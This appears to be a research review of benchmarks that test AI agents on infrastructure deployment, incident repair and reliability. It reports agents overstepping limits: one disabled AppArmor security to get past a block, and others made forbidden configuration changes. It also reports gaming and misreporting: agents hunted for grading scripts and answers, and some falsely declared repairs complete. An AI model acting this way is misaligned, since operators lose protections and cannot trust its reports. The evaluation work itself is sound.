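Zhang and colleagues found an even wider gap between files that deploy and files that meet the requirements. A cloud engineer listed the resources and settings that 51 of their tasks required. On average, 59% of the models' final files contained all the required resources and 41% contained all the required settings, but only 25.2% contained both. Claude 3.7 did best with 31.4%, although it could deploy 93% of its files within 15 attempts. Some of the gap may come from vague requests, since they note that people often specify infrastructure ambiguously, but an agent at a company would receive vague requests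 too.

Source code does not always contain the information a model needs to configure a deployment. In *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments*, Grynets, Fursov and colleagues (2026) gave a model the source code of three multi-service applications and asked it to write the files for running them. All three applications worked, one of them after a version update. The model correctly identified the services, their ports and their databases, but it left out the barriers between networks and the limits on which ports outsiders could reach, and it served the web pages in a way meant for development. Source code shows that a payment service talks to a database, but usually not whether the company wants to keep other services away from that database. Grynets and colleagues conclude that somebody has to write such decisions down separately. A company would need much the same document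 for tool qualification.

### Security of the files

Vargas and colleagues tested whether models write secure Terraform for storage, encryption keys and networks on AWS. Seven models each wrote 510 files for 17 scenarios in or before May 2026. The researchers checked the valid files with two free scanners, Checkov and Trivy. A file passed Checkov if it broke no applicable rules, and passed Trivy if it had no problem of medium severity or worse.

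When the request did not mention security, no file from the three large commercial models passed Checkov, and only 11 passed Trivy. The researchers then added general advice to the request, such as encrypting data and blocking public access. The most detailed version listed the scanners' rules and the settings each rule requires. The last two columns of the table show the results for that version.

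| Model | Valid file | Terraform accepts the plan | Valid files that pass Trivy | Valid files that pass Checkov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.4% | 71.2% | 92.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 59.4% | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 62.4% | 16.4% | 1.4% |

GPT-5.4 wrote the most valid files but did worst on security. Its files passed Trivy about twice as often with the general advice as with the detailed list. The list led it to add encrypted logs with dependencies that Trivy could not resolve, so its low score may partly reflect a limit of the scanner. When Vargas and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the scanners' reports and let it try again, 61.4% of its revised files passed Trivy, but only 2.8% passed Checkov. When Trivy describes a problem precisely, a model can often fix it with a change in one place, whereas many Checkov rules require a new resource, such as a log, and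 changes elsewhere to connect it.

The Checkov figures overstate how dangerous the files are. The two rules that files broke most often require a storage bucket to send notifications when it changes and to have a copy in another region. A bucket without these features can still be secure, and a bank may have legal reasons to keep data in one region. Counting only files that pass every rule also lowers the figures sharply. In the IaCGen study, files passed 75.3% of Checkov's individual rules on average, but only 8.4% of files passed every rule that applied to them. A file with an independent 75% chance of passing each of nine rules has about an 8% chance of passing them all.

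Neither study reports scores for engineers on the same tasks, so the results cannot show whether the models are worse than engineers. Earlier research cited by Vargas and colleagues found that configuration written by people often breaks security rules too. Given these results, a company should not expect secure files from a model unless it asks for them and checks the output.

### Building software and deploying a system

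An agent that deploys software has to run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. *DevOps-Gym* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on over 700 tasks from Java and Go projects. The best agent, Claude Code with the model Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 51.85% of the build and configuration tasks, such as repairing a failed build or moving a project to a different build tool. With the same model, the agent Aider completed only 5.55%. A company therefore has to evaluate the model together with the software that runs it.

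Claude Code identified the problem in only 20.56% of the monitoring tasks, in which it had to notice a slow fault such as a memory leak. Many agents looked at the system once instead of watching it, or mistook normal variation for a fault. An agent in charge of a canary release could make both mistakes, which is another reason to leave the comparison to ordinary release software. When Tang and colleagues combined building, monitoring, fixing and testing into one task, no agent completed it. Claude 4 Sonnet dates from 2025, though, and current models would probably do much better. DevOps-Gym also leaves out release pipelines and cloud infrastructure.

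The most recent results come from Gao, Yang and colleagues in *InfraBench* (August 2026). They set agents 12 tasks, most of them repairs, and gave them full administrator access to real or virtual servers, usually for half an hour. Each of 18 combinations of agent and model attempted every task three times. The best, Claude Code with Fable 5, completed 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly (77.8%). Cursor with Grok 4.5 completed 27, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 completed 26.

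Only one of the 12 tasks is a deployment, in which the agent sets up the storage system Ceph on a group of machines. It was the hardest task, with an average score of about 34%, counting partial credit. Fable 5 scored 87%, Claude Opus 5 47% and Grok 4.5 28%. Only Claude Opus 4.8 got full marks on all three attempts. But an audit of the commands found that in one attempt it had broadly disabled AppArmor, which restricts what programs may do, because a single AppArmor profile was blocking its work. The grading software checked whether Ceph worked, so the agent lost no points for this. At a bank, the change would have left the new servers with less protection than the security team believed they had.

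Gao and colleagues also grouped their checks by purpose. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked and 80.9% of those on whether it would still work after a restart, but only 38.9% of those on cleaning up afterwards. The cleanup figure is weak evidence because it comes from two tasks, and in one of them almost every agent left the same incident marker behind. The restart failures are more worrying for deployments, since a setting that disappears at the next restart can cause an outage weeks after the agent has finished.

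Some scores may be too high. The audit flagged 27 of 16,511 commands, and in 22 of these an agent was looking for the grading software or the answers. One agent ran the grading script, and another twice downloaded the published solution. Gao and colleagues kept these attempts in the results. They found no such commands from Fable 5.

InfraBench is too small to show that an agent meets any of the limits calculated earlier for rollouts. By the rule of three, even 36 successes in 36 attempts would rule out only failure rates above about 8%, and the best agent failed in 22% of attempts. A payment company whose canary catches every bad rollout could tolerate failures in about 3% of rollouts. The 22% and 3% figures are not directly comparable, because InfraBench's tasks were chosen to be hard and the agents had no reviewer. An agent that mostly changes single numbers in a file would fail far less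 often.

Gao and colleagues plan to add tasks in which an agent redesigns a cloud system after an incident and moves it to the new design while it keeps running. They have not yet published results for these tasks, so InfraBench does not yet measure how well agents migrate a system under load. None of these studies tested a model released in autumn 2026. Newer models will probably score higher, since earlier ones improved quickly. In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 completed 36.1% of InfraBench attempts perfectly, and its successor Sonnet 5 completed 63.9%.

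### Checking configuration before release

A company can catch many of these errors with a deterministic check that runs before Terraform changes anything. Terraform can export its plan as data, and a policy program such as Open Policy Agent can check it against rules. For the payment database, the rules might require at least 30 days of backups, encrypted storage and no public address. The agent's file would break all three, so the release system would reject it.

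The check should cover the plan as well as the file, because the same edit can be harmless on a new system and destructive on an existing one. Suppose a scanner reports that a year-old database has unencrypted storage. The agent adds `storage_encrypted = true`, which resolves the finding. But Terraform cannot encrypt an existing database of this type in place, so it deletes the database and creates an empty one. Because the file also sets `skip_final_snapshot = true`, AWS does not save a final copy of the data. The plan would show that Terraform must replace the database, so a rule that blocks any plan that deletes a database would stop the change.

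IaC-Eval, the IaCGen study and the text-to-Terraform evaluation would all miss this error, because in each the model only creates new resources. SWE-InfraBench starts from existing code, but that code does not manage a live system with data. An agent could therefore score 100% on all four and still delete the payment records when deployed.

Simple rules can also miss a combination of settings. A scanner might reject any firewall rule that admits the whole internet (`0.0.0.0/0`). An agent could instead write two rules, one for `0.0.0.0/1` and one for `128.0.0.0/1`. Each covers half of all IPv4 addresses, so together they admit every address. Formal analysis catches this kind of error by translating the firewall and access rules into logic. A solver then either finds an outside address that can reach the database or proves that none exists, without trying addresses one by one.

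Such a proof covers only the question asked and the rules in the model. It would not reveal that backups are kept for seven days or that the customer wanted a serverless cluster. It would also miss a firewall rule an engineer had added by hand, unless the analysis read the live settings. Neither method can predict everything that happens when the change goes live. In the IaCGen study, 42.7% of the files that passed the format and settings checks failed to deploy. The payment service's limit of 60 connections would also pass a scanner, because it is wrong only in combination with other settings.

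Agents may also learn to pass the scan without fixing the problems it is meant to catch. Checkov lets an engineer switch off a rule for one resource with a comment in the file, so an agent that can edit the file can exempt its own configuration from the rule. The company would have to ignore such comments or require a person to approve them.

An engineer could reduce errors of intent by writing rules for each request before the agent starts, as IaC-Eval did. But writing correct rules takes skill, and about a quarter of the benchmark's rules needed correction even though experts wrote them and had time to get them right. For a one-off request, reading the agent's file may be quicker. Rules are more worthwhile for recurring requests, such as a standard database with 30 days of backups, because a company can test them once on known good and bad files and then use them hundreds of times.

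## Experiments on repairing and running live systems

To test whether an agent can repair a live system, researchers usually start an application made of many small services on a test cluster, send it simulated customer traffic and introduce a fault. The agent investigates, attempts a fix and reports that it has finished. A program then checks whether the application has recovered.

In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) built 90 problems of this kind. In one, the test software gives a service in a small social network the wrong port number, so requests to that service fail. The agent can read logs, performance figures and traces, which follow individual requests from service to service. It can also run commands in Kubernetes, a widely used system that starts, restarts and connects the services. The agent first submits a written diagnosis and later reports that its repair is complete.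 A program then checks that the fault is gone and that users' requests succeed.

Grading the diagnosis is harder, because two correct diagnoses can use different words. SREGym has a language model answer nine yes-or-no questions about each diagnosis, such as whether it names the service where the fault began rather than a service that failed as a result. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model's verdict matched an expert's 95 times.

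An agent's score also depends on how strictly the grading software defines recovery. In the older benchmark ITBench, a script that just kept restarting services could pass 8 of 18 repair problems because it cleared the alert, even though it didn't fix the fault. Agents sometimes look for similar shortcuts, so newer benchmarks hide the grading software from them.

### Wrong diagnoses and lucky repairs

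Clark and colleagues tested four combinations of agent and model, with and without unrelated disturbances such as brief network delays. Across these tests, the agents diagnosed the problem correctly in 38.1% to 72.6% of runs and repaired it in 40.4% to 78.5%. Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6 did best overall, getting both right in 60.7% of runs without disturbances and 53.7% with them.

Disturbances made diagnosis worse in every combination. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly they found. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real fault but ignored it because it was unrelated to the disturbance the agent was already investigating.

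Agents did not always need a correct diagnosis to repair the system. They succeeded 68% to 89% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 22% to 62% of the time after a wrong one. Some recognised a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy without understanding the cause, while others kept trying. With Sonnet 4.6 and no disturbances, Stratus, an agent designed for operations work, averaged 3.82 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. Failed attempts do no harm on a test cluster, but on a payment service each one is another unreviewed change to production. A company should therefore count an agent's attempts as well as its successes.

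The agents did much worse on the 13 problems with kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks lacked. Without disturbances, Claude Code got both diagnosis and repair right in 60.8% of runs on problems taken from older benchmarks, but in only 28.2% of runs on the new ones. Codex with GPT-5.4 did so in 57.8% and 15.4% of runs, respectively. In one of the new problems, a disk occasionally fails to return data. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling in every run and never proposed examining the disk.

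Another new kind of problem is a self-sustaining overload. In SREGym's example, services wait only 50 milliseconds for a reply and may retry up to 30 times. A brief strain on the processors makes requests time out, the services resend them, and the extra requests keep the system overloaded after the strain has passed. Agents usually found the part of the problem that was visible in the application's settings, but none also identified the resource shortage it interacted with.

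Each of these figures for the new problems comes from only 39 runs, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Claude Code did better on the new problems with disturbances (48.7%) than without. The models are also several generations old.

Investigating for longer does not reliably produce a better diagnosis. In a test of diagnosis alone by Artificial Analysis (2026), the best model scored 47% in May. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns on average and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 turns and scored about 46%. Agents lost marks for naming extra causes, which some models did after long investigations. In production, naming an extra cause could lead an agent to change a working service.

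### Right diagnosis, wrong action

Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, tested models separately on diagnosing faults and choosing repairs. They recorded 302 incidents in a demonstration web shop. For each, a model had to name the faulty service and the kind of fault, then choose an action and its target. The strongest models named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents, but only 36.8% to 60.3% of their repair plans were valid. Even when these models identified both the service and the kind of fault correctly, 39.5% to 62.0% of their plans were invalid.

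Suppose the shopping cart service cannot look up another service's network address. A model may correctly report an address fault affecting the cart but then propose restarting the cart. The lookup would still fail after the restart because the fault is not in the cart. Models also restarted services when they should have rolled back a routing rule or raised a memory limit.

The study probably overstates the problem for agents on live systems. Its models chose a single plan from a fixed set of seven operations and could not see the results or try again. SREGym's agents could do both, which may be why they did better after a correct diagnosis.

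The diagnoses were also coarse. Qi and colleagues gave the true service and fault type to a simple table that assigns one action to each fault type. The table produced valid plans for 59.9% of incidents, almost the same share as the best model managed after a correct diagnosis. An operator who knows only that the checkout has a routing fault still can't tell which of its rules to roll back. A company that wants to base repairs on an agent's diagnosis should therefore require the agent to name the exact setting that is wrong and its correct value.

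### Complete fixes that still failed

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and checked their repairs more strictly. Its 20 tasks covered three applications: an online shop, a business management system and a workplace chat service modelled on Slack. Agents had limited permissions and an hour for each task.

A repair has to pass two checks, called gates. For the outcome gate, customer traffic continues for three minutes after the agent finishes, and errors and response times must stay close to those of the healthy application. For the safety gate, the test software restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. It also checks that protected data is intact and that the agent changed only what the task allowed. Ordinary software runs both checks, without a language model as judge. On every task, a scripted correct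 repair passed and doing nothing failed.

Suppose an agent raises the payment service's connection limit on the running copies but not in the configuration file. Payments recover, so the agent passes the outcome gate. But the old limit will return at the next restart, so the agent fails the safety gate. An agent that emptied an overloaded queue by deleting the payments in it would also fail.

Fu and colleagues ran ten models at several levels of reasoning effort, for 3,000 runs in total. The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest effort setting, passed 64.3% of the time. Across all settings, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 54%. Because the test had only 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra runs from 43% to 74%, which is too wide to rank the two models reliably.

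Agents carried out every action of the reference repair in 55% of runs, but only 59% of those runs passed. About half of the failed runs (340 of 672) failed only the outcome gate. In some, the agent declared success while a service was still restarting or a queue was still draining. More often, the agent had fixed the cause but not the damage, such as duplicate records or a large backlog. At the payment company, correcting the connection limit would let new payments through, but somebody would still have to find and refund the customers who had paid twice.

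In nearly all the other failures, 329, the agent broke a safety rule. In 145 of these runs, it moved a maintenance job from one unsafe time to another. In 38, it corrected the size of a database connection pool and then raised it past the maximum.

| After the complete fix, the agent | Runs | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed nothing more | 638 | 69.6% |
| Made further changes | 931 | 53.0% |
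| Declared success within 2 minutes | 441 | 71.7% |
| Declared success after 2 to 10 minutes | 782 | 59.9% |
| Declared success after 10 minutes or more | 143 | 18.6% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that agents should test the repaired service under load and otherwise leave it alone. The table supports this less strongly than it seems to, because an agent that sees customers still getting errors has good reason to keep working, so the runs that go badly also take longer. Fu and colleagues also compared runs of the same task, but this doesn't remove the problem. Still, their advice takes little effort to follow, and watching a service without changing it is unlikely to do harm.

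Agents were also poor at noticing that they had fixed only part of a problem. Twelve of the tasks had more than one fault. In 595 runs of these tasks, the agent carried out part of the reference repair. It declared the work complete in 549 of them, but only 15 passed. In a separate experiment, the test software brought a database fault back about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had solved the problem, each time after a single test that succeeded before the fault returned.

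In 448 of the 1,948 failed runs, the agent also changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change. Fu and colleagues have details for 439 of these runs. In 261, the setting belonged to a different part of the system from the fault, and in 57 it was the right setting but the new value was out of bounds. The agents could not see the checks, so some may not have known that a change was off limits. This makes the experiment a weaker test of obedience than those with explicit instructions. The result for the company is similar whether or not the agent knew, and the company could block many of these changes with permissions or a deterministic check on the allowed values.

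More reasoning raised the pass rate only slightly. Among eight models with the same five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of a run rose from $1.46 to $3.38. Because there were few tasks, the true effect could range from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 13.8. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was an exception, improving from 23% to 42%.

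### Database administrators and agents on the same faults

Most of these studies do not test people, but *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares human database administrators with automated systems on 106 faults created in running PostgreSQL databases. A repair counted as safe if it fixed the problem without breaking safety constraints. The administrators safely repaired 99 of the faults (93.4%), while the best automated system safely repaired 19 (17.9%).

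Across all 848 automated runs, systems diagnosed the fault correctly in 32.7%, repaired it in 19.6% and repaired it safely in 12.4%, so more than a third of the successful repairs were unsafe. Systems made safe repairs in 19.6% of runs on the easier faults and 7.6% of runs on the harder ones. On this evidence, agents were very far from matching humans at database repair in July 2026, when the benchmark came out.

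Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, although nobody has published a human score to compare them with. *DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in November on 454 faults in PostgreSQL and MySQL. GPT-6 Astra did best with 56.24 out of 100, and no agent built on another model scored above 45. Most of the score depends on how fast the database runs after the repair, so it is not a pass rate. An agent gets 80 of the 100 repair points for restoring the original speed, more for exceeding it, and none if the database remains at least eight times slower. The rest of the score is a language model's grade for the written diagnosis. The faults are harder than average, because Zhao and colleagues chose candidates that an agent with an older model had repaired badly.

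GPT-6 Astra's most common failure was to get the database working but leave it slow. In one PostgreSQL test, a transaction left open was blocking other work while background programs kept sending large updates. The agent ended the blocking sessions, then spent four rounds removing connections that kept coming back. A database administrator reviewing the case objected that ending active sessions can interrupt someone's work. The administrator would have worked out with the transactions' owners how to finish them, and traced the updates to the program sending them. An agent can do this only if it knows who owns each program and can reach them, which few of these tests make possible.

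### About 60 faults in an hour

On-call engineers often face several problems at once, with no list of them. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this in *SRE-Marathon*. Their software introduces about 60 faults in an hour, some through faulty code that has passed its tests and gone through the normal release process. On average, about six faults are active at once. The agent is not told when a fault begins. It sees only a growing list of alerts and has to work out which ones come from the same fault.

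For each fault, an agent earns a third of the marks for grouping the alerts correctly, another third for also naming the responsible service and the faulty code or setting, and the last third for a repair. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. It uses fixed rules to group the alerts and calls a language model once per turn to diagnose them and plan repairs. A runbook, here a program that follows fixed rules without a language model, came second with 33.5 and beat 17 of the 18 combinations of method and language model.

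All the methods had low repair rates, the highest being the runbook's at 2.4%. In the main runs, there were only three faults on which any method earned full marks. As faults accumulated, most language-model agents filed more incident reports but seldom took more action.

These results are probably weak evidence of what the best current agents could do. Tian and colleagues used two cheap models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and spent less than $8 on each run. The agent gets a turn every two minutes and has to finish it within 110 seconds. Each fault disappears by itself after four to twelve minutes, and a repair counts only if it comes before then. An agent gets about four turns during an eight-minute fault, and the methods that were best at grouping alerts needed one or two of those turns to notice the fault. In one run, Claude Code identified the service affected by a bad release and rolled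 it back on its fourth attempt, two minutes before the fault was due to end, but the service did not recover in time.

Tian and colleagues chose the fault rate to stress the agents, not to match a normal hour in production. With five faults per run, one of the simpler agents scored 38.9 and handled 16.7% of the faults completely. In the full test, it scored 25.4 and handled none completely. The smaller runs differed in other ways too, so the number of faults may not explain the whole difference. No human team took the test. Most companies with 60 faults in an hour would stop all releases and call in more engineers.

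The runbook's high rank still suggests that a company should write fixed rules for common incidents before it pays for an agent. But a high score did not always mean that customers were better off. Slow and failed requests affected 11% more traffic with the runbook than when nobody intervened, and 8% less with the best-scoring method. One of the other methods increased the harm by half.

### From a test score to a decision about production

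Suppose an engineer at the payment company takes 30 minutes on average to restore service after an alert. The company lets an agent try first. The agent succeeds in 60% of incidents, close to the best Incident-Arena score, and takes five minutes. In the other 40%, it gives up after ten minutes without doing any harm, and the engineer then takes the usual 30, so these outages average 40 minutes. The overall average falls to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 40, or 19 minutes.

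If the agent falsely reports success after five minutes when it fails, and an hour passes before anyone notices, those outages last 95 minutes and the average rises to 41 minutes. An agent with a 60% success rate can therefore shorten or lengthen the average outage by more than a third, depending on what it does when it fails.

In about five out of six failed Incident-Arena runs, the agent declared that it had finished, which is the more harmful way to fail. The assumed delay of an hour is too long for a fault that customers notice, because the original alert would keep firing. It may be too short for duplicate charges, or for a repair that disappears at the next restart. The company could reduce this risk by not letting the agent close incidents. Monitoring software could first require the service to stay healthy for ten minutes, then restart one of its 20 copies to see whether the repair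 lasts.

One argument for using agents is that they are fast. In Incident-Arena, half of the agents that took a correct action did so within 3.3 minutes, about the time Haria allows for an engineer just to reach a desk. In a full outage, even a 3.3-minute delay would use up most of the monthly error budget for a 99.99% availability target.

These scores are more useful for learning how agents fail than for predicting how often one would fail at a particular company, because the researchers chose faults for variety or difficulty. If most of the company's incidents come from bad releases that a rollback fixes, an agent could do much better there than in these tests. It could do worse if the company's systems depend on each other in undocumented ways. The company would learn more by recreating its last 50 incidents on a copy of its systems and comparing the agent's repairs with those its engineers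 made. Only production records, such as those Google has begun to publish, can show how agents handle incidents that nobody selected.

Nearly all of these tests also contain a fault every time, so they never penalize an agent for changing a healthy system. ORCA-bench, which tests diagnosis from recorded data, is an exception. Fu and colleagues report that it has 195 cases without a fault and 884 with one, and that the weakest model invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. In operations, false alarms can easily outnumber real incidents. If the payment company gets 1,000 alerts a month and only 50 need a repair, an agent that makes an unnecessary change after 5% of the other 950 will make about 48 such changes a month, almost one for every real incident.

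OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are newer than any agent in these experiments and would probably score higher. In Incident-Arena, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 37% of its runs and the later GPT-6 Astra passed 59%. Models also differed in how they failed. GPT-6 Astra ran out of time in 32% of its failures and made a forbidden change in 9%, while Claude Fable 5.1 ran out of time in 5% and made a forbidden change in 25%. A company choosing between two models with similar pass rates should probably prefer the one that more often fails by running out of time, because a forbidden change may add a second fault.

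## Experiments on staying within instructions and repeating results

A pass rate is an average over many tasks, so it does not show whether an agent would succeed again at a task it has completed once. An agent with a 90% pass rate completes ten independent tasks in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If its failures cluster, it completes all ten more often, but it also fails several of the ten more often.

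A 90% success rate may come from an erratic agent that succeeds nine times out of ten at every kind of task, or from a consistent one that always fails at one kind of task in ten and always succeeds at the rest. If the payment company asks for the same kind of change ten times, the erratic agent has a 35% chance of getting all ten right, while the consistent agent gets all ten right for 90% of the kinds of change. Pan and colleagues call average success the least informative form of evidence and recommend also counting how often every repeated trial succeeds.

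### Twenty runs of the same task

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or granting an employee access to an application. Each agent attempted every task 20 times, starting from the same records each time. An attempt passed only if the agent made the right changes and no others.

| Model | Average over single runs | Tasks passed in all 20 runs |
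|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differed by about one point on a single run, but the number of tasks GPT-6 Astra passed on every run was more than two and a half times Kimi-K3's. Qwen3.8-27B passed 89.4% of the tasks at least once, so a vendor could make it look excellent by showing only the model's best attempts.

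None of these agents failed purely at random. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of passing each task, it would pass a given task 20 times in a row about once in 3,500 tries. Its failures must therefore be mostly on particular tasks. Some of the variation may also come from the test, because a language model plays the customer and can answer differently each time.

These are office tasks, and nobody has published results from 20 runs per task for deployment work. Other tests with fewer runs per task show the same gap. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent using a Claude Sonnet model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but passed only 12 of them all five times. A benchmark that ran each task once could have counted any of the other 12 as a success.

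A model can also score higher on average than another but be less reliable. On the programming tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in 26.6% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 got full marks at least once on 47 tasks, against 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra got full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, against nine for Claude Opus 5.5. These counts are small, but the difference matters when choosing an agent. A company that wants a configuration file can ask for five versions, test them all and keep one that works, but it can't do this with repairs to a live service, because each attempt changes the system.

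Repeating a task many times doesn't replace testing more tasks. A hundred runs of each of ten tasks give a precise success rate for those ten but little information about any other task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates variation between runs from differences between tasks when it estimates uncertainty.

### The Princeton reliability measures

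Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, divide reliability into four dimensions and measure them in twelve ways.

| Dimension | What they measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains after tool faults, changes in data format and rewording of the instructions |
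| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How many tasks the agent completes without breaking a rule, and how much harm the violations could do |

They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, and they used the 26 tasks that had passed a check for errors. Each agent attempted every task five times.

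Outcome consistency for one task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, p is 0.8 and the score is 0.6², or 0.36. The score is 1 if all runs end the same way and 0 if they split evenly between success and failure. An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, so the measure makes sense only alongside accuracy.

Five runs also tend to make an agent look more consistent than it is. An agent with a true success rate of 80% will sometimes succeed in all five by luck, and its expected consistency score over five runs is 0.49. Separately, the preprint's formula gave zero to any task on which the runs disagreed. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public results page, explains the correction to the formula.

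Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, while overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

This is weaker evidence of stagnation than it seems. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score to be independent of accuracy, and even the least accurate agent gets 0.69, partly because it fails so consistently. Most agents already score close to the maximum for coping with tool faults, which leaves little room for improvement. Newer agents fail less often, but the results suggest their remaining failures are not much easier to predict.

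Some of the individual measures are more useful to an operations team than the total score. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Order matters in a database migration, for example, because a backup made after the change doesn't protect the original data. Agents also handled broken tools better than reworded requests. In the worst case, rewording reduced an agent's accuracy by about a quarter, so two engineers who ask for the same change in different words may get different results.

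Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a separate constraint and leave it out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent scores 0.8 on each of the other three dimensions and does the worst possible harm in one task out of 100. Its safety score would be 0.99, so including safety would raise its average from 0.80 to about 0.85.

τ-bench also tests obedience to explicit rules, such as verifying a customer's identity and refunding the correct amount, whereas the agents in Incident-Arena could not see all the limits on their changes. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. According to Princeton, the most compliant agent broke a rule in about 1% of tasks over the two benchmarks, and the least compliant in 33%. At 1,500 rollouts a month, even 1% would mean 15 violations. A language model judged the violations, so these rates may be off by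 a few points.

Rabanser and colleagues want companies to set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot into production. The idea comes from safety engineering, though they misstate the SIL 4 failure limit as 10⁻⁵, when IEC 61508 allows up to 10⁻⁴ per demand. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adapts the approach for finance by keeping every measure separate and setting the minimums before testing starts. That order makes it harder for a bank to adjust its requirements to fit an agent it already wants to buy. Neither source gives minimum scores for deployment work.

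### Longer tasks at higher success rates

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, but not for 99%. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

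METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% trends are similar, but they start from a much lower level. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two. If the logistic curve that METR fits to the logarithm of task length still held at higher success rates, the agent's 99% horizon would be about three minutes and its 99.9% horizon about 12 seconds. This extrapolation is too uncertain to plan around, but it shows why a ten-hour 50% horizon doesn't mean an agent is reliable enough for a ten-minute rollout that must almost never fail.

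METR's runs also show both kinds of failure. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and gave mixed results on the rest. These measurements are now of little use for assessing the strongest models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

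### Vague instructions

An agent can complete a task and still do something the engineer did not want. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* with UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 operations jobs such as deleting a branch, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. They based the jobs on documented incidents, security flaws and the behaviour of real tools.

Each job has 32 versions of its instruction, 2,208 in all. The versions differ in how clearly they state the intended action (four levels), how exactly they name the target (four levels), and whether the action affects a contained system or a shared one where a mistake would spread (two levels). The system and the correct action stay the same, so any difference in behaviour comes from the wording.

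Suppose the payment company's code repository has three branches, or parallel versions of the code. An engineer has finished with `tmp/pool-test`, a colleague is still working on `tmp/refund-fix`, and `main` holds the live code. The instruction "Delete the remote branch `tmp/pool-test`" is clear, but "Clean up the old temp branch" could refer to either temporary branch. Given the second instruction, an agent might delete `tmp/refund-fix` by mistake, or delete everything beginning with `tmp/`, which would remove the right branch but also destroy the colleague's work. It could avoid both mistakes by taking a few seconds to ask which branch the engineer meant.

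Ordinary software compared the system before and after each run. It counted a run as a safe success only if the agent took the intended action, touched no wrong target and did not go further than necessary. The table combines the results for five pairings of a model and an agent program. The last three columns cover only runs in which the agent acted, and a single action can both touch a wrong target and go further than necessary.

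| Instruction | Agent acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target named exactly | 70.9% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target at its vaguest | 59.5% | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Intended action fully stated | 72.3% | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Intended action at its vaguest | 58.5% | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Contained system | 65.5% | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Shared or production system | 64.0% | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

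Naming the target made the greatest difference, presumably because an agent can often infer the action from the target but not vice versa. Even with an exact target, almost a third of actions went wrong. Some of those instructions were vague about the action, though, and Ji and colleagues do not report a separate result for fully explicit instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents overstep when given them.

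The abstract states that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary, depending on the agent, but that range covers only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. The higher range is more relevant to an operator checking a change that an agent has just made, and the lower one is a better guide to how much damage to expect from 100 vague requests.

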